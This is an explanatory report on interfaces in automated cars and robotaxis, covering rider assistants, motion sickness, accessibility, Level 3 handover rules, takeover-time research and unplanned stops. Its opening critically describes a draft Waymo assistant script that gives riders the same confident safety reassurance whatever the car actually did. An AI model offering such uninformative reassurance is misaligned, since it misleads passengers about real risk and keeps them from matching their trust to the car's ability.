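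Waymo's draft set different rules for nervousness and criticism. If a rider asked "Is this safe?" or remarked "That seems close", the assistant had to acknowledge the rider's feelings, then briefly and confidently say something about safety. In the sample reply, the assistant said that the car sees everything around it and keeps a safe distance. If a rider questioned or complained about something the car had just done, the assistant had to make a general statement about safety without explaining, confirming or denying anything. Under these rules, the assistant would not have given a real answer to "Why did we brake?" even if it had the data.

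The ban on speculation is reasonable for software that cannot see the road. The reassurance is harder to defend, because a rider who says something seems close may be right. She would hear the same confident reply whether the car had left two metres or twenty centimetres, so the reply could comfort her but could not help her match her trust to the car's ability. A more honest script would acknowledge her worry, say that the assistant can't see the traffic, and mention the animated view and the pull-over button.

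The draft also shows how easily an assistant can misinterpret a short spoken command. "Stop" was listed among the phrases for ending the conversation, and the scripted reply explained which button to press to close the assistant. A separate rule covered requests to stop the car, such as "can you stop here?" A frightened passenger who shouted "Stop!" might therefore have been told how to close the assistant.

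None of this shows how the released assistant answers a nervous rider. A Waymo spokesperson told TechCrunch at the time that some of the features "may or may not come" to riders. At least one thing has changed since the draft assistant, which could only direct riders to the pull-over button. The assistant in the Ojai accepts pull-over requests by voice.

### Agents with names, voices and bodies

Experiments on in-vehicle agents suggest that an agent's manner affects people's feelings more readily than their judgement of the car. In *Happiness and high reliability develop affective trust in in-vehicle agents*, Zieger, Dong and colleagues (2023) put 48 students in a simulated Level 3 car with a small humanoid robot beside them. On each drive, the robot warned of five events, such as a jaywalker or fog, and asked the student to take over for three of them. Each student drove once with an accurate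 robot and once with one that got about a third of the details wrong, for instance by announcing an obstacle miles further away than it was. Before driving, the students spent 12 minutes writing about a memory that made them happy or angry, or a neutral one.

Happy students with the accurate robot reported more affective trust, which rests on an emotional bond, than the other students did with the inaccurate robot. They also drove more smoothly when they took over. Mood and accuracy both differ in that comparison, so it can't separate their effects. The students' cognitive trust, which rests on evidence of ability, did not differ significantly, although one robot was regularly wrong. With 16 students in each mood group, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. It is still a little worrying that so many errors had no clear effect on cognitive trust, which should depend on accuracy.

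Zieger and colleagues also review earlier work on agents' names and voices. In one experiment, people in an automated car with a name, gender and voice stayed more relaxed during an accident than people in the same car without these features. They did not report significantly more trust, but they blamed the car less for the accident, which it could not have avoided. In another experiment, a submissive voice improved drivers' situation awareness in a Level 3 car, while a dominant voice improved it when people drove themselves. An operator that chooses a friendly persona therefore also influences how much passengers blame the car when something goes wrong, which is a reason to keep the persona plain.

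### Why reading a screen makes people sick

Drivers rarely get motion sickness, but *Visually induced motion sickness correlates with on-road car sickness* reports a rate of 46% among passengers. The leading explanation is a mismatch between the motion the body senses and the motion the brain expects. Drivers expect a turn because they are steering, but a passenger watching a film feels the car turn while looking at a picture that doesn't move with it.

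Screen position affects how much of the road a passenger can still see. The head-up display that Carsten and Martens describe roughly halved the share of people with discomfort. *Looking forward* (2018) also found less carsickness with a screen at windscreen height than with one at glove compartment height.

Both of these studies compared a high screen with a low one, but robotaxi passengers usually sit in the back. Xie and colleagues tested three positions for a rear-seat screen on real roads in Guangzhou: hung from the roof above the front seats, fixed at eye level behind the front seat, and low down between the front seats. Twenty-four people prone to motion sickness each took six rides of about 40 minutes, three with a view out and three with the windows covered. They watched documentaries and rated their symptoms every minute from 0 (no problems) to 10 (vomiting).

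The roof screen caused the least sickness. When riders could see out, the odds of at least mild symptoms with the roof screen were 0.27 times those with the screen behind the front seat and 0.32 times those with the low screen. For example, if half the riders had symptoms with the screen behind the seat, about 21% would have them with the roof screen. Covering the windows multiplied the odds by about 2.8 for the roof screen and 4 for the screen behind the seat. Riders answered questions about the films roughly equally well in every condition, so they had apparently paid equal attention.

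Xie and colleagues think the roof screen kept more of the road in riders' peripheral vision. The screen also did best with the windows covered, so head posture may matter as well. The riders were susceptible and had an average age of 21, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to other passengers.

The Ojai's passenger screens are directly in front of the seats, so they seem closer to the position behind the front seat than to the roof. How much this matters depends on their height and on whether riders glance at the arrival time or watch 40 minutes of film. Waymo trips can be short. The draft instructions record 732 trips by Wong totalling 11,256 minutes, or about 15 minutes each. Many riders will also be looking at a phone in their lap, where the position of the car's screen makes no difference. Xie and colleagues cite work in which moving indicators on the phone's display reduced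 motion sickness.

### Warning the body before the car moves

An automated car plans its manoeuvres before making them, so it can give passengers some of the advance notice that drivers have. Reuten's experiment tested such warnings on a track in Sweden. Fourteen Volvo employees rode in the back of a car driven by a person. They couldn't see out, and the car accelerated, braked and changed lanes in an order they couldn't predict. On one ride they had no warning. On another they heard a spoken word about a second before each manoeuvre, and on a third they felt two quick bursts of vibration from motors in the seat cushion.

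The researchers measured the benefit as *R* = (*C* − *A*)/(*C* + *A*), where *C* is the sickness score without cues and *A* the score with them. Zero means no benefit, and 1 means the cues removed all symptoms. Vibration gave an *R* of 0.26, or about 40% less sickness. Speech gave an *R* of 0.10, or about 18% less, which was not statistically significant. Vibration was significantly better than speech in the direct comparison.

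Speech may still reduce sickness slightly. *Knowing what's coming* found that sound cues reduced sickness in a laboratory, and Reuten and colleagues calculate the same *R* of 0.10 for that experiment. Their earlier laboratory work gave a combined *R* of only 0.06 for advance cues. They suggest that cues helped more on the track because the motion there was harder to predict. If so, cues may help less in a robotaxi with clear windows, where passengers can often see bends coming.

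Riders disagreed about how pleasant the cues were, and several wanted to be able to turn them off. An optional vibrating seat seems the best option for anyone reading or watching a film. The car should use it only for manoeuvres strong enough to cause sickness, with a clearly different vibration for anything urgent.

### Riders who can't see, hear or reach the screen

Blind passengers often rely on a sighted driver to describe the traffic and what is outside the door when they get out, as *Rethinking Accessible Prototyping Methods for Blind and Visually Impaired Passengers* (2025) notes. Speech from the car is the obvious replacement, but it is hard to decide how much the car should say. The online experiment in *Effects of Auditory Information for People With Visual Impairments* compared safety information alone, safety information with the car's actions and route updates, and a fuller version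 that added sights and details of the destination. A car could let the rider choose among these levels.

More speech helps least when passengers are getting out, because they also have to listen for traffic. *Light My Way* (2025) began with a workshop where five blind or visually impaired people assessed three rough prototypes. They preferred touch for an overview of the surroundings and sound for critical information. The researchers then built PATHFINDER, which combines touch, sound and light, and tested it with 16 blind or visually impaired people. It took significantly less mental effort than sound alone, and participants felt safe using it in both urban and rural scenes. The light is useful because many people with visual impairments have some sight. Passengers who feel safe may still miss an approaching cyclist, so the car should warn them automatically.

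Blind advocates asked for braille inside cars and spoken updates during the ride, according to Waymo's *Advocates share what people who are blind want from autonomous driving*. *Same Driver, new vehicle* describes Waymo's Ojai vehicle as having braille and working with screen readers, which read a display aloud. Waymo's cars can also announce the start of the ride and other key events, according to the National Council on Independent Living (NCIL), a US disability organisation.

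The Gemini icon is an awkward way to start a voice assistant because Li places it in the bottom-right corner of the touchscreen, where a blind rider can't find it by feel. A screen reader may help, and requiring a press keeps the microphone off until the rider wants it. A raised button with a braille label would also keep the microphone off until pressed, and it would be easier to find.

Waymo's screens show deaf riders the text of spoken trip updates and a message when a support agent needs to call, according to Waymo's *Accessibility features*. Captions work best if they stay on the screen longer than the spoken sentence, since deaf riders don't hear a sound that tells them to look up. A flash of cabin light or a vibrating seat could alert them instead. The draft assistant accepted typed questions as well as speech, but a deaf rider would also need answers in text.

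These experiments provide the least evidence about older riders. Zieger's students and Xie's riders averaged 21 years old, and Reuten's participants averaged 34. The Ojai's low step, flat floor, seat handle and larger buttons should help people with stiff joints or unsteady hands. Slower speech, larger text and a way to repeat the last message are sensible additions, but designers still need to test them with people in their seventies and eighties.

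A wheelchair user may never see any of these interfaces. Waymo offers wheelchair-accessible vehicles, but people drive them.

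## Handing control back to a human driver

A fallback driver may be absorbed in a film when her Level 3 car reaches a limit of its automation. The interface then has a few seconds to get her attention, tell her what to do and confirm that she is actually driving before the automation disengages. How well the handover goes depends partly on what she learned earlier, both before and after she switched the system on.

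Most of the binding rules come from the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which applies to automated lane keeping systems, its term for Level 3 motorway systems. The original version limited them to 60 km/h. The current series of amendments, in force since January 2023, permits up to 130 km/h, but a car may exceed 60 km/h only if it can change lanes by itself on the way to a safe stop. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), an online record of the amendments, lists later supplements on topics including data recording and lane changes, and none of its summaries mentions handover timing. GRVA, the UN working party on automated vehicles, has proposed another supplement on cars that can use the system in more than one territory, for a vote in March 2027.

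### How long the automation will last

Danner (2025), in *Development of an HMI Concept to Communicate the Availability*, a Munich dissertation written in cooperation with Audi, argues that how useful people find automation may depend on how well they can do other things while the car drives, and so on how long it will keep driving. A driver could deal with several emails in twenty minutes of automated driving, but might not bother to get out a laptop if roadworks were four minutes away.

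Danner collected drivers' information needs in a focus group and an exploratory simulator study, designed displays based on them and tested the displays in further simulator studies. His final design shows why automation is unavailable and how long until it becomes available. It also shows how long automation will last before the driver switches it on. This information made people accept the system more and find the display more usable. The studies also indicated that people did better at their other activities and felt they understood the system better.

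These gains are mostly in convenience, but there may be a safety gain too. People holding a device take longer to take over, and a driver who knows she has two minutes left can finish her message and put the phone away before the takeover request.

The European project MEDIATOR, which ran from 2019 to 2023, also concluded that drivers need to see the time remaining. In *Development and evaluation of a human machine interface to support mode awareness*, Tinga, van Zeumeren and colleagues (2023) drew up requirements from a literature review and five experiments with 146 people in total. One of the strictest was that the car must continuously show the time left in the current mode. Their design has a timer in front of the driver and strips of light on the dashboard and steering wheel. As a change of mode approaches, the strips shrink towards the middle of the wheel, so the driver can tell roughly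 how much time is left without reading a number. In the project's final recommendations, *Guidelines safe HMI design*, van Grondelle, van Egmond and colleagues (2023) report that people appreciated the countdown on the steering wheel.

A countdown can also mislead drivers, who might treat all of a displayed "18 minutes" as guaranteed. The car knows from its map where the motorway exit is, but Regulation 157 also lists events the car can't know about in advance, including roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings and a load falling from a truck. Tinga and colleagues describe the figure as a likely estimate, and Danner devoted one of his studies to displaying how certain the estimate is, although his summary of the final design leaves this out. The wording "exit in 18 minutes" might help because, unlike "automation available for 18 minutes", it stays true if heavy rain ends the automation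 after five.

### Switching the system on

Under Regulation 157, the system is off each time the driver starts the car and stays off until she deliberately turns it on. To do so, she must be in her seat, belted and available to take over. The car must be on a road that is closed to pedestrians and cyclists and physically separates the two directions of traffic. The system must also have passed its self-check, and the recorder that logs who was in control must be working.

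If a driver presses the button to activate the system and lets go of the wheel at once, nobody is steering if the car has refused the request. The car has to show her that it has refused, but the regulation only requires a visual message. Successful activation also needs only a visual signal, made up of a symbol, such as a steering wheel with an "A", and a second indication that she can notice at the edge of her vision, such as a lit section of the steering-wheel rim. Switching off normally requires a sound as well. A driver who presses the button and reaches for her phone could miss a silent refusal, so a careful carmaker would add a sound to the refusal message.

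Tinga and colleagues' display announces the next mode shortly before it becomes available, 15 seconds ahead in one example. This way, the driver doesn't have to keep trying the button and has time to check the road before handing over control.

While the system is on, the car must keep checking that the driver is able to take over. It must have detected at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or a conscious head movement, in the last 30 seconds. If it hasn't, it warns the driver, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it must issue a takeover request. It must also issue one if the driver unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second. The driver may therefore look away from the road for a long time, but may not sleep or move to the back seat.

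### The takeover request

Regulation 157 calls a takeover request a "transition demand". If the event that prompts it is known in advance, such as the end of the motorway, the car must issue the demand early enough to stop before that point if the driver does nothing. Otherwise, the car must issue the demand as soon as it detects the event. The table shows what happens after the demand.

| Time after the request | What Regulation 157 requires |
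|---|---|
| 0 seconds | A visual signal together with a sound, a vibration or both, and a picture of hands and a steering wheel. Films and other activities on the car's own screens stop. |
| 4 seconds at the latest | A stronger warning, including one that the driver can feel unless the car is standing still. |
| Until at least 10 seconds | The car keeps driving. It may slow down but normally may not stop unless something blocks its way. |
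| 10 seconds or later | If the driver has not taken over, the car starts a minimal risk manoeuvre. The hazard lights come on and the instruction becomes more urgent, for example by flashing red. |
| Standstill | The system switches off and the hazard lights stay on. The driver can't use the system again until she has restarted the car. |

The minimum warning is normally ten seconds, and a carmaker may allow more. But if the car or the system fails severely, the car may begin to stop immediately, so the driver may get less warning. The car is still supposed to try to make a safe handover possible.

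The regulation doesn't require a reason or a countdown, and explanatory text beside the picture of the hands is optional. Carsten and Martens wanted both a reason and a countdown, and van Grondelle and colleagues also recommend that the car clearly explain why the driver has to take over. A planned handover leaves plenty of time for this, and a message such as "Motorway ends in 2 km" could appear a minute or more before the formal request. In an unplanned handover, the reason has to be short enough not to delay the driver, who also has to look at the road. "Roadworks, take the wheel" is more helpful than a sentence about sensor confidence because it suggests where to look.

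MEDIATOR's designers gave every change of control the same pattern of three signals with two intervals between them. Only the length, strength and type of signal vary, so that drivers learn the pattern from routine handovers and recognise it in urgent ones. They also warn that waking a driver is not enough, because she has to stay attentive until she takes control. A gentle early notice could fail if she looks up, sees nothing alarming and returns to her film.

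### Confirming that the person is driving

Regulation 157 sets conditions for switching the system off, so that an accidental touch of the wheel, for example with a knee, does not return control to the driver. The driver can switch it off by steering firmly enough while holding the wheel, or by braking or accelerating with a hand on the wheel. Pressing the brake pedal without a hand on the wheel only leads to a takeover request. During a request, taking hold of the wheel is enough if the system also confirms that the driver is attentive. Drivers count as attentive if they are looking mainly at the road ahead, looking at the mirrors, or turning their head towards the driving task.

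These conditions show where her hands and eyes are, but they can't show whether she has understood the traffic.

Changes to this check are under discussion as part of a broader set of rules. The United Nations (2026) circulated a draft Regulation 185 on automated driving systems on 30 July. It will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the parties to the underlying agreement object. The draft relies on a documented safety case rather than fixed tests, and the carmaker must show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

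In October, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed changes to the draft's handover rules, which GlobalAutoRegs lists. The driver could look between several areas that matter for driving instead of having to keep her eyes on one, but she would also have to be physically positioned to operate the controls and have responded appropriately to the transfer of control. The car would gradually reduce its own steering and braking as she took over, and could increase them again if it began to move unsafely. If she was not ready when the time ran out, the car would cancel the handover, tell her why and bring itself to a safe state.

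Gradual transfer addresses a weakness of a single switching point, where all the steering passes to the driver at once. But it also creates a period when the driver and the car are both steering. The driver would need some way to tell how much of the steering she was doing, or she might relax because the car still felt stable.

### What ten seconds amount to on the road

At 95 km/h, the top speed of Mercedes's Level 3 system in Germany, a car travels 264 metres in ten seconds. The table adds the distance needed to stop if the driver doesn't respond and the car brakes at 4 metres per second squared, the hardest braking that Regulation 157 normally intends for a minimal risk manoeuvre. The last column gives the minimum forward detection range that the regulation requires of a car's sensors.

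| Speed | Distance in 10 seconds | Distance to stop | Total, rounded | Minimum sensor range ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 35 m | 200 m | 46 m |
| 95 km/h | 264 m | 87 m | 350 m | 83 m |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 163 m | 520 m | 150 m |

A car at 130 km/h that only just meets the sensor requirement would detect a stationary lorry 150 metres ahead, about four seconds before reaching it, which is too late for a ten-second takeover request. The regulation therefore requires the car to stop by itself behind a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane, and to keep driving while it waits for the driver to take over. The ten seconds are useful for limits that the car can predict or that develop slowly, such as a motorway exit or worsening rain.

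Slowing down during the takeover request helps a little. If a car at 130 km/h braked gently at 1 metre per second squared for the whole ten seconds, it would travel 311 metres instead of 361 and hand over at 94 km/h. Drivers behind would have to slow down too, so the car can't brake very abruptly.

### How quickly people take over

The largest body of evidence is about takeover time, the interval between the request and the moment when the driver resumes control. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies using three methods of analysis. All three showed that drivers took over faster on average when the situation was more urgent, when they were not holding a device, when they were not doing something that required looking away, and when they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment. Takeovers were also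 faster with a request that drivers could hear or feel than with a visual request alone or no request. Age had no consistent effect.

The more recent *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, associates takeover alerts with 64.7% shorter takeover times and head-up displays with 14.8% shorter times. The large effect of alerts is expected, since a driver who gets no alert has to notice the problem herself. A 14.8% reduction would shorten a 3-second takeover to about 2.6 seconds, so at 130 km/h the car would travel 16 metres less before the driver took over. *Non-driving-related tasks and drivers' takeover time* (2024) reviewed 42 papers on what drivers were doing before the request. It found that most of the factors that might change the effect of these activities on takeover time were not significant across different scenarios,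 and it recommends adapting the system to the individual driver.

The case for using more than one channel is therefore strong, up to a point. Regulation 157 already requires two at the start of a takeover request, and within four seconds it adds a signal that the driver can feel. Most of the gain probably comes from adding sound, since a person looking at a phone can miss a light but seldom misses a sound. These analyses provide less evidence on whether a third or fourth signal helps.

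The average also doesn't show how long the slowest drivers take, and they matter most. Zhang and colleagues found that the average and the spread of takeover times were highly correlated, so times vary more in conditions where the average is longer. Suppose that takeover times follow a bell curve. With an average of 3 seconds and a standard deviation of 1, about 2 drivers in 100 need more than 5 seconds. If both figures double, about 2 in 100 need more than 10, and the car begins to stop before they have taken over. Martens and Zhang, two members of the 2019 team, make the same point in *Transition from automated to manual driving* (2020), where they describe collisions as outliers in the distribution of takeover times. They also note that the participants knew they were in an experiment and that comparisons between studies show correlations, not causes.

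### Fast reactions and good takeovers

A faster takeover is not necessarily a safer one. Drivers respond faster in urgent situations, which suggests that those with more time use it. A two-second takeover may be an alarmed grab at the wheel, without the mirror checks a driver might make in six seconds. Liang, Calvert and van Lint's (2025) review of research on time budgets fits this interpretation, describing slower but better takeovers when drivers have longer budgets. An alert that shortens the response by half a second is therefore an improvement only if the driver still looks around before steering.

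*The influence of a color themed HMI on trust and take-over performance* (el Jouhri, el Sharkawy and colleagues, 2023), an experiment in Delft, shows how much the two measures can differ. It put 45 people aged 18 to 28 in a simulated Level 3 car on a foggy motorway. While the car drove, they played Angry Birds on a phone mounted beside the steering wheel. Four times in about half an hour, the traffic ahead slowed sharply and the car prompted them to brake.

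One group of 15 heard only a repeated sound. The other two groups heard the same sound and saw a drawing of a brake pedal with the word "Brake" on a central display, while light strips around the cabin turned red for one group and blue for the other. The table gives the average results.

| Interface | Reaction time | Takeovers in which the car did not have to brake |
|---|---|---|
| Sound only | 3.23 s | 7.5% |
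| Sound, display and red light | 2.81 s | 26% |
| Sound, display and blue light | 3.08 s | 11.25% |

The two groups with lights and a display reacted significantly faster than the group with sound alone. They also trusted the car more and found their task clearer, though they rated the takeover requests as more stressful. People found red light much more urgent than blue, but reaction times did not differ significantly between the two colours. Because the lights and the display always came together, it is unclear which of them helped. The word "Brake" may account for much of the benefit, since braking was the right response every time.

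The last column is more troubling because, even in the best group, the car had to brake for the driver in about three-quarters of the takeovers. The differences between the interfaces were not significant. Part of the reason the car braked so often is that participants had little time. The vehicle ahead was 80 to 150 metres away when the request came, which a car at 100 km/h covers in about three to five seconds. The measure was also strict, as the car stepped in when a collision was less than two seconds away at the current closing speed. El Jouhri and colleagues consider this too cautious because it ignores the braking already under way.

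The reaction times leave out the two or three people who didn't respond to each request, so the averages make all three interfaces look slightly better than they were. With practice, the average for sound alone fell from 4.07 seconds at the first request to 2.95 at the fourth. Somebody who commutes in a Level 3 car would get plenty of practice at taking over to leave the motorway but might meet an unexpected request only a few times a year, so the first-request average seems the better guide to emergencies.

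Most participants also thought they had handled the takeover themselves when the car had braked. This mistake was most common with sound alone. The lights went out when the automation resumed control, which made the change clearer.

### Cars that offer both Level 2 and Level 3

The Delft drivers were mistaken about who had braked, and a car with several kinds of automation gives people many more chances to be wrong. BMW offered its 7 Series with a Level 3 system for slow motorway traffic and a Level 2 system that let drivers take their hands off the wheel at higher speeds. The two could feel much the same to a driver, because in both the car steered itself along the same road while the driver's hands were free, but Level 2 required the driver to keep watching the road.

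When a Level 3 system switches off, Regulation 157 forbids the car from automatically changing to any other function that continuously steers it or controls its speed. Otherwise, the car could move to hands-free Level 2 when a traffic jam clears, and a driver who was reading might not notice. Neither the driver nor the car would then be watching for every hazard. Under the regulation, the driver has to drive before choosing assistance. Emergency braking and similar safety functions stay on, and a steering aid may fade out gradually to help the driver get used to steering again.

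In December 2025, Germany and the United Kingdom proposed letting an automated system fall back to assisted driving, and GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project* lists the proposal among the documents for the newer UN rules. This could help, because a driver who has just looked up might steer better with lane keeping still on than with no help. But the car would still be steering itself, so the driver would lose the clearest sign that her role had changed. The interface would have to provide another sign, and it would be safer to require her to hold the wheel at first, even in a car that normally allows hands-free Level 2 driving.

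MEDIATOR's design is meant to prevent confusion about the driver's role by changing the whole cabin instead of one symbol. Amber light means "Assisted driving", where the driver must keep monitoring, and purple means "Piloted driving", where the car drives. The same colours appear in strips on the wheel and dashboard, on the displays and in the light around the doors. In assisted driving, the central screen also greys out email and social media, which reminds the driver of her role when she might be tempted to forget it, without making her read a warning.

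Eighteen people tried the design in virtual reality, in small groups, and the designers fixed problems between sessions. Tinga and colleagues report that people understood it well and found it usable. The participants watched and commented in a simple virtual scene but did not drive, and the study focused on recognising modes rather than moving between them. The results are a good reason to test the design on the road, but they don't show that people absorbed in a film would notice amber turning to purple or back.

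The design also makes a questionable simplification by using "piloted driving" for both Level 3, where the driver must be ready to take over, and Level 4, where she may sleep. The designers expected the car to move between these levels by itself and wanted to spare drivers another label. They distinguish the two by subtler means, such as dimming the purple light and moving the steering wheel away from the driver at Level 4. A tired driver might learn that purple means she can sleep. The moving wheel is a much better cue than the dimmer light because it is hard to miss and its return could warn her early that she will soon have to drive.

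Drivers can be confused even when there is no mode change for the car to announce. Tinga and colleagues cite an experiment in which the automation failed without warning and participants who missed the failure ended up on the hard shoulder. A display can't help if it still shows "on" because the software has not detected the failure. Regulation 157 therefore requires the system to check itself continuously, but a self-check finds only the faults its designers anticipated.

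### Why carmakers have pulled back

Mercedes-Benz began selling a Level 3 system, Drive Pilot, in Germany in 2022, and BMW followed with Personal Pilot L3. In early 2026 Mercedes paused Drive Pilot and BMW dropped Personal Pilot L3. According to press reports, the reasons were limited demand and high cost. Both companies shifted their focus to Level 2 systems, which work on far more roads.

Other companies are going ahead. General Motors plans an "eyes-off" system for 2028, starting with the Cadillac Escalade IQ, and presents it as the next step after Super Cruise, its hands-free Level 2 system. Volkswagen has launched Level 3 in China. The retreat in Germany therefore shows that two expensive systems with narrow limits did not find enough buyers, and perhaps that Danner was right to connect usefulness with how long automation lasts. A driver gets little for her money if her car can take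 over only in slow traffic and she has to put her laptop away whenever the traffic speeds up.

It doesn't show that people failed to take over safely, because neither company gave that as its reason. But critics of Level 3 have long argued that no display can solve the handover problem. The person has to step in when conditions have become too difficult for the machine, after a period when she had no reason to follow them. A louder alarm can wake her faster, but it doesn't tell her what the traffic did in the last two minutes.

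For emergencies, the evidence supports this argument. In Delft, better signals shortened reaction times by less than half a second, and most takeovers still needed the car's help. A car that detects an obstacle four seconds ahead has no time to hand over control properly, and one that fails silently issues no request. Practice is unlikely to help much either, because drivers get less of it as the system improves.

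The argument is much weaker for planned handovers. A motorway exit is on the map, so the car can show the remaining time from the start, give the reason, remind the driver a minute ahead and still leave at least ten seconds for the formal request. If the driver doesn't respond, the car stops by itself. A car stopped in a motorway lane may be hit from behind, even with its hazard lights on, but good notice should make such stops rare.

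A carmaker could therefore have the car handle every emergency itself and ask the driver to take over only when there is plenty of time. This would make the interface's task manageable, but it would require much of the equipment and testing of a Level 4 system, and the buyer would still have to stay awake in the driver's seat. The cost of doing Level 3 properly may account for much of the price customers were unwilling to pay, though the companies' stated reasons aren't that detailed.

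A car without a steering wheel can't hand control to a passenger. When its automated driving system can't continue, it has to stop or get remote help from a person, and passengers can only wait and try to find out what is happening.

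## Telling passengers about unplanned stops, faults and help

A Level 4 car that reaches a limit has no fallback driver to call on, so it performs a minimal risk manoeuvre, usually a stop, and waits until it can continue. Waymo warned riders in 2024 that its cars would pull over or, if necessary, stop in the road, though passengers may expect a parking space.

### From the stop to the restart

The causes of unplanned stops range from trivial to serious. *Transparency in highly automated shuttles* (2025), a summary of research at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), mentions leaves on the road as well as accidents. In its advice on interrupted rides, Waymo also lists mechanical faults and flat tyres, and explains that a car sometimes needs only a moment to determine how to proceed. At first, a passenger can't tell whether the stop will last ten seconds or an hour.

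If the car can't find a way forward, it asks for remote assistance. *Transparent internal human-machine interfaces in highly automated shuttles* (Brandt, Wilbrink and Oehl, 2024) describes assistants who set waypoints for the car and might let it break a rule, for example by crossing a lane marking to get round an obstacle. The researchers expect such requests to continue because developers can't foresee every situation a car will meet. Each car needs help only occasionally, so one assistant can cover many cars.

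The person helping the car may not be the person talking to the passenger. At Waymo, "fleet response" agents respond to the car's requests for information, while Support agents speak to riders. Brandt and colleagues point out that an assistant busy with the car may have no time to reassure its passengers.

The table sets out what a passenger needs at each stage, with invented messages.

| Stage | What the passenger needs | Example |
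|---|---|---|
| The car stops | The cause, and whether to stay seated | "A van is blocking the street. Please keep your seat belt on." |
| The car asks for help | Who is helping, and how to reach a person | "A remote assistant is looking for a way round. Press Support to talk to us." |
| The wait | How long it will take, and when she will next hear something | "About four minutes. Next update in two." |
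| The car can go on | A warning before it moves, and the new arrival time | "Moving off now. Arriving at 18:42." |
| The car can't go on | Who is coming, how to get out safely, and another way to travel | "Sam is six minutes away. If you have to get out, use the right-hand door." |

Staying seated is the right advice for most stops, especially on a fast road, but not when the cabin is filling with smoke. Passengers therefore need to know how to get out even when the car's instructions are to stay inside.

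Waymo's procedure, in the version it gave riders in November 2025, covers most of the items in the table. Support calls through the car's speakers or the rider's phone and explains whether the car can continue by itself. If it can't, Support sends a Roadside Assistance specialist and stays on the line until the specialist arrives. The passenger screen shows the specialist's name and picture and maps the location of their vehicle. The specialist, wearing a yellow safety vest, unlocks the car from outside, gets into the driver's seat and drives to the destination. Waymo also tells riders that the doors may click as they unlock, a sound that could alarm someone alone at night.

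Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004*, filed with California's regulator in January 2026, adds that the company's agents can now arrange a replacement ride after an interrupted trip.

### The blocked road in Berlin

Brandt and colleagues at DLR tested how much of this information helps. In their online study, 49 people aged 20 to 69 imagined riding a driverless shuttle through Berlin's Tegel district to visit a friend, and saw a picture of the shuttle stopped in front of a car blocking the road. They then looked at pictures of the shuttle's display, which showed a map of the route and the places where passengers would get off.

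Each participant saw five versions of the display in random order. The simplest showed nothing about the stop, and the other four were built up from it by adding one item at a time. After each picture, participants rated how well they understood the shuttle and could predict what it would do, using four questions from a trust questionnaire that normally uses a scale of 1 to 5. They also rated the display's usability out of 7.

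| Added to the display | Understanding | Usability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the stop | 2.78 | 4.29 |
| A symbol and "Obstacle detected" | 3.39 | 4.91 |
| "Sent request to technical assistance." | 3.56 | 4.79 |
| The expected delay | 3.86 | 5.16 |
| A progress bar with the next steps of the remote support | 4.13 | 5.06 |

Understanding rose by 1.35 points in total. Naming the obstacle accounted for 0.61 of this and was the only single addition that made a significant difference. The progress bar added 0.27, which was not significant. Some smaller additions made a significant difference in combination. The display with the expected delay was significantly better than the one that only named the obstacle, and the full display was significantly better than the one whose information ended with the request for help.

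Brandt and colleagues always presented the obstacle first, when passengers had no other information, so their design can't establish that the cause is the most important thing to tell them. The delay might have produced the big jump if it had come first.

Participants had also just seen the car in the way, so they learned from "Obstacle detected" only that the shuttle had detected it too. A passenger looking up from a phone would also learn that something was in the way, and might gain more from the message.

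Usability differed little between the displays, and only the display that included the delay scored significantly higher than the plainest one. Brandt and colleagues saw no clear sign that the extra information overloaded anyone.

Participants then rated how important each part of the display was to them during such a stop, and rated it again while imagining they were late for an appointment. On a seven-point scale, the second rating was higher by 0.61 points for the current time, 0.55 for the arrival time and 0.24 for the expected delay. These increases may partly reflect the method, because everyone answered in the same order and the second question mentioned being late. Even so, a stopped car should keep showing the arrival time and update it.

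The experiment used only one scene, shown in still pictures, and Brandt and colleagues acknowledge that people who compare five versions may guess what the researchers hope to find. Participants judged their own understanding, but nobody tested whether they could predict the shuttle's next move. Participants also didn't wait through a real delay, so the expected delay on the display could not turn out to be wrong.

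Brandt and colleagues did not measure trust either. They suggest that passengers who take no part in the driving may come to trust a shuttle through experience, without understanding it. In its summary of the study, DLR reports that transparency strengthens trust, although the experiment did not test this.

Yekta and Schöning (2024), in *HMI for Autonomous Vehicles*, list about thirty interfaces from earlier research, only two of which were meant even partly for Level 4. They also sketch an untested design for emergencies such as a deer on the road. Cabin lighting would show that the car has recognised the animal, and a tactile signal would prepare passengers for a swerve.

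Deng and He's interviews give more direct evidence because their riders had used real robotaxis. The riders wanted explanations of unusual events, which fits the DLR result. In 2025 DLR said the next steps were to test its findings in simulators and real vehicles and to study how much information is enough.

### Stopping the car, calling for help and getting out

Robotaxi passengers can't drive the car, but they can usually request a stop, talk to somebody and open a door. The table combines information from Waymo's *In-car features* and Tesla's *Cybercab Rider Guide* (2026), which covers a two-seat robotaxi with no steering wheel or pedals. The last row comes from a Waymo spokesperson.

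| Car | What the passenger does | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, Cybercab | Touches Support on the screen | A call to a support agent begins. |
| Waymo | Chooses "Pull over" in the app or on the screen | The car looks for a safe place to stop unless she cancels. Support may call to check on her. |
| Cybercab | Touches "Pull Over" | The car stops at the roadside as soon as it safely can. Support may call. |
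| Cybercab | Presses the STOP button between the ceiling lights | The car makes an immediate request to pull over, ends the ride and connects her to Support. |
| Cybercab | Pulls the door lever all the way up | The door unlatches mechanically. The car ends the trip and stops in its lane, though at high speed it may pull over instead. |
| Waymo | Pulls the door handle twice | The first pull unlocks the door and the second opens it. |

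None of these controls stops the car as directly as a brake pedal. Tesla warns that pulling over may take longer on a highway, and a frightened passenger who sees no reaction may press again or try something else. Tesla's guide says passengers can pull the door lever if the car does not stop after a request or if they are in imminent danger. An on-screen message such as "Request received, stopping after the bridge" would give them a reason to wait instead of pulling the lever.

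A gentle lift of that lever opens the door of a parked Cybercab but does not stop a moving one. A full pull releases the door and makes the car stop. A panicked rider is likely to pull hard. Tesla warns in its guide that ending a trip improperly can cause an accident and even death, but few riders will have read the guide, and those who have may not remember it.

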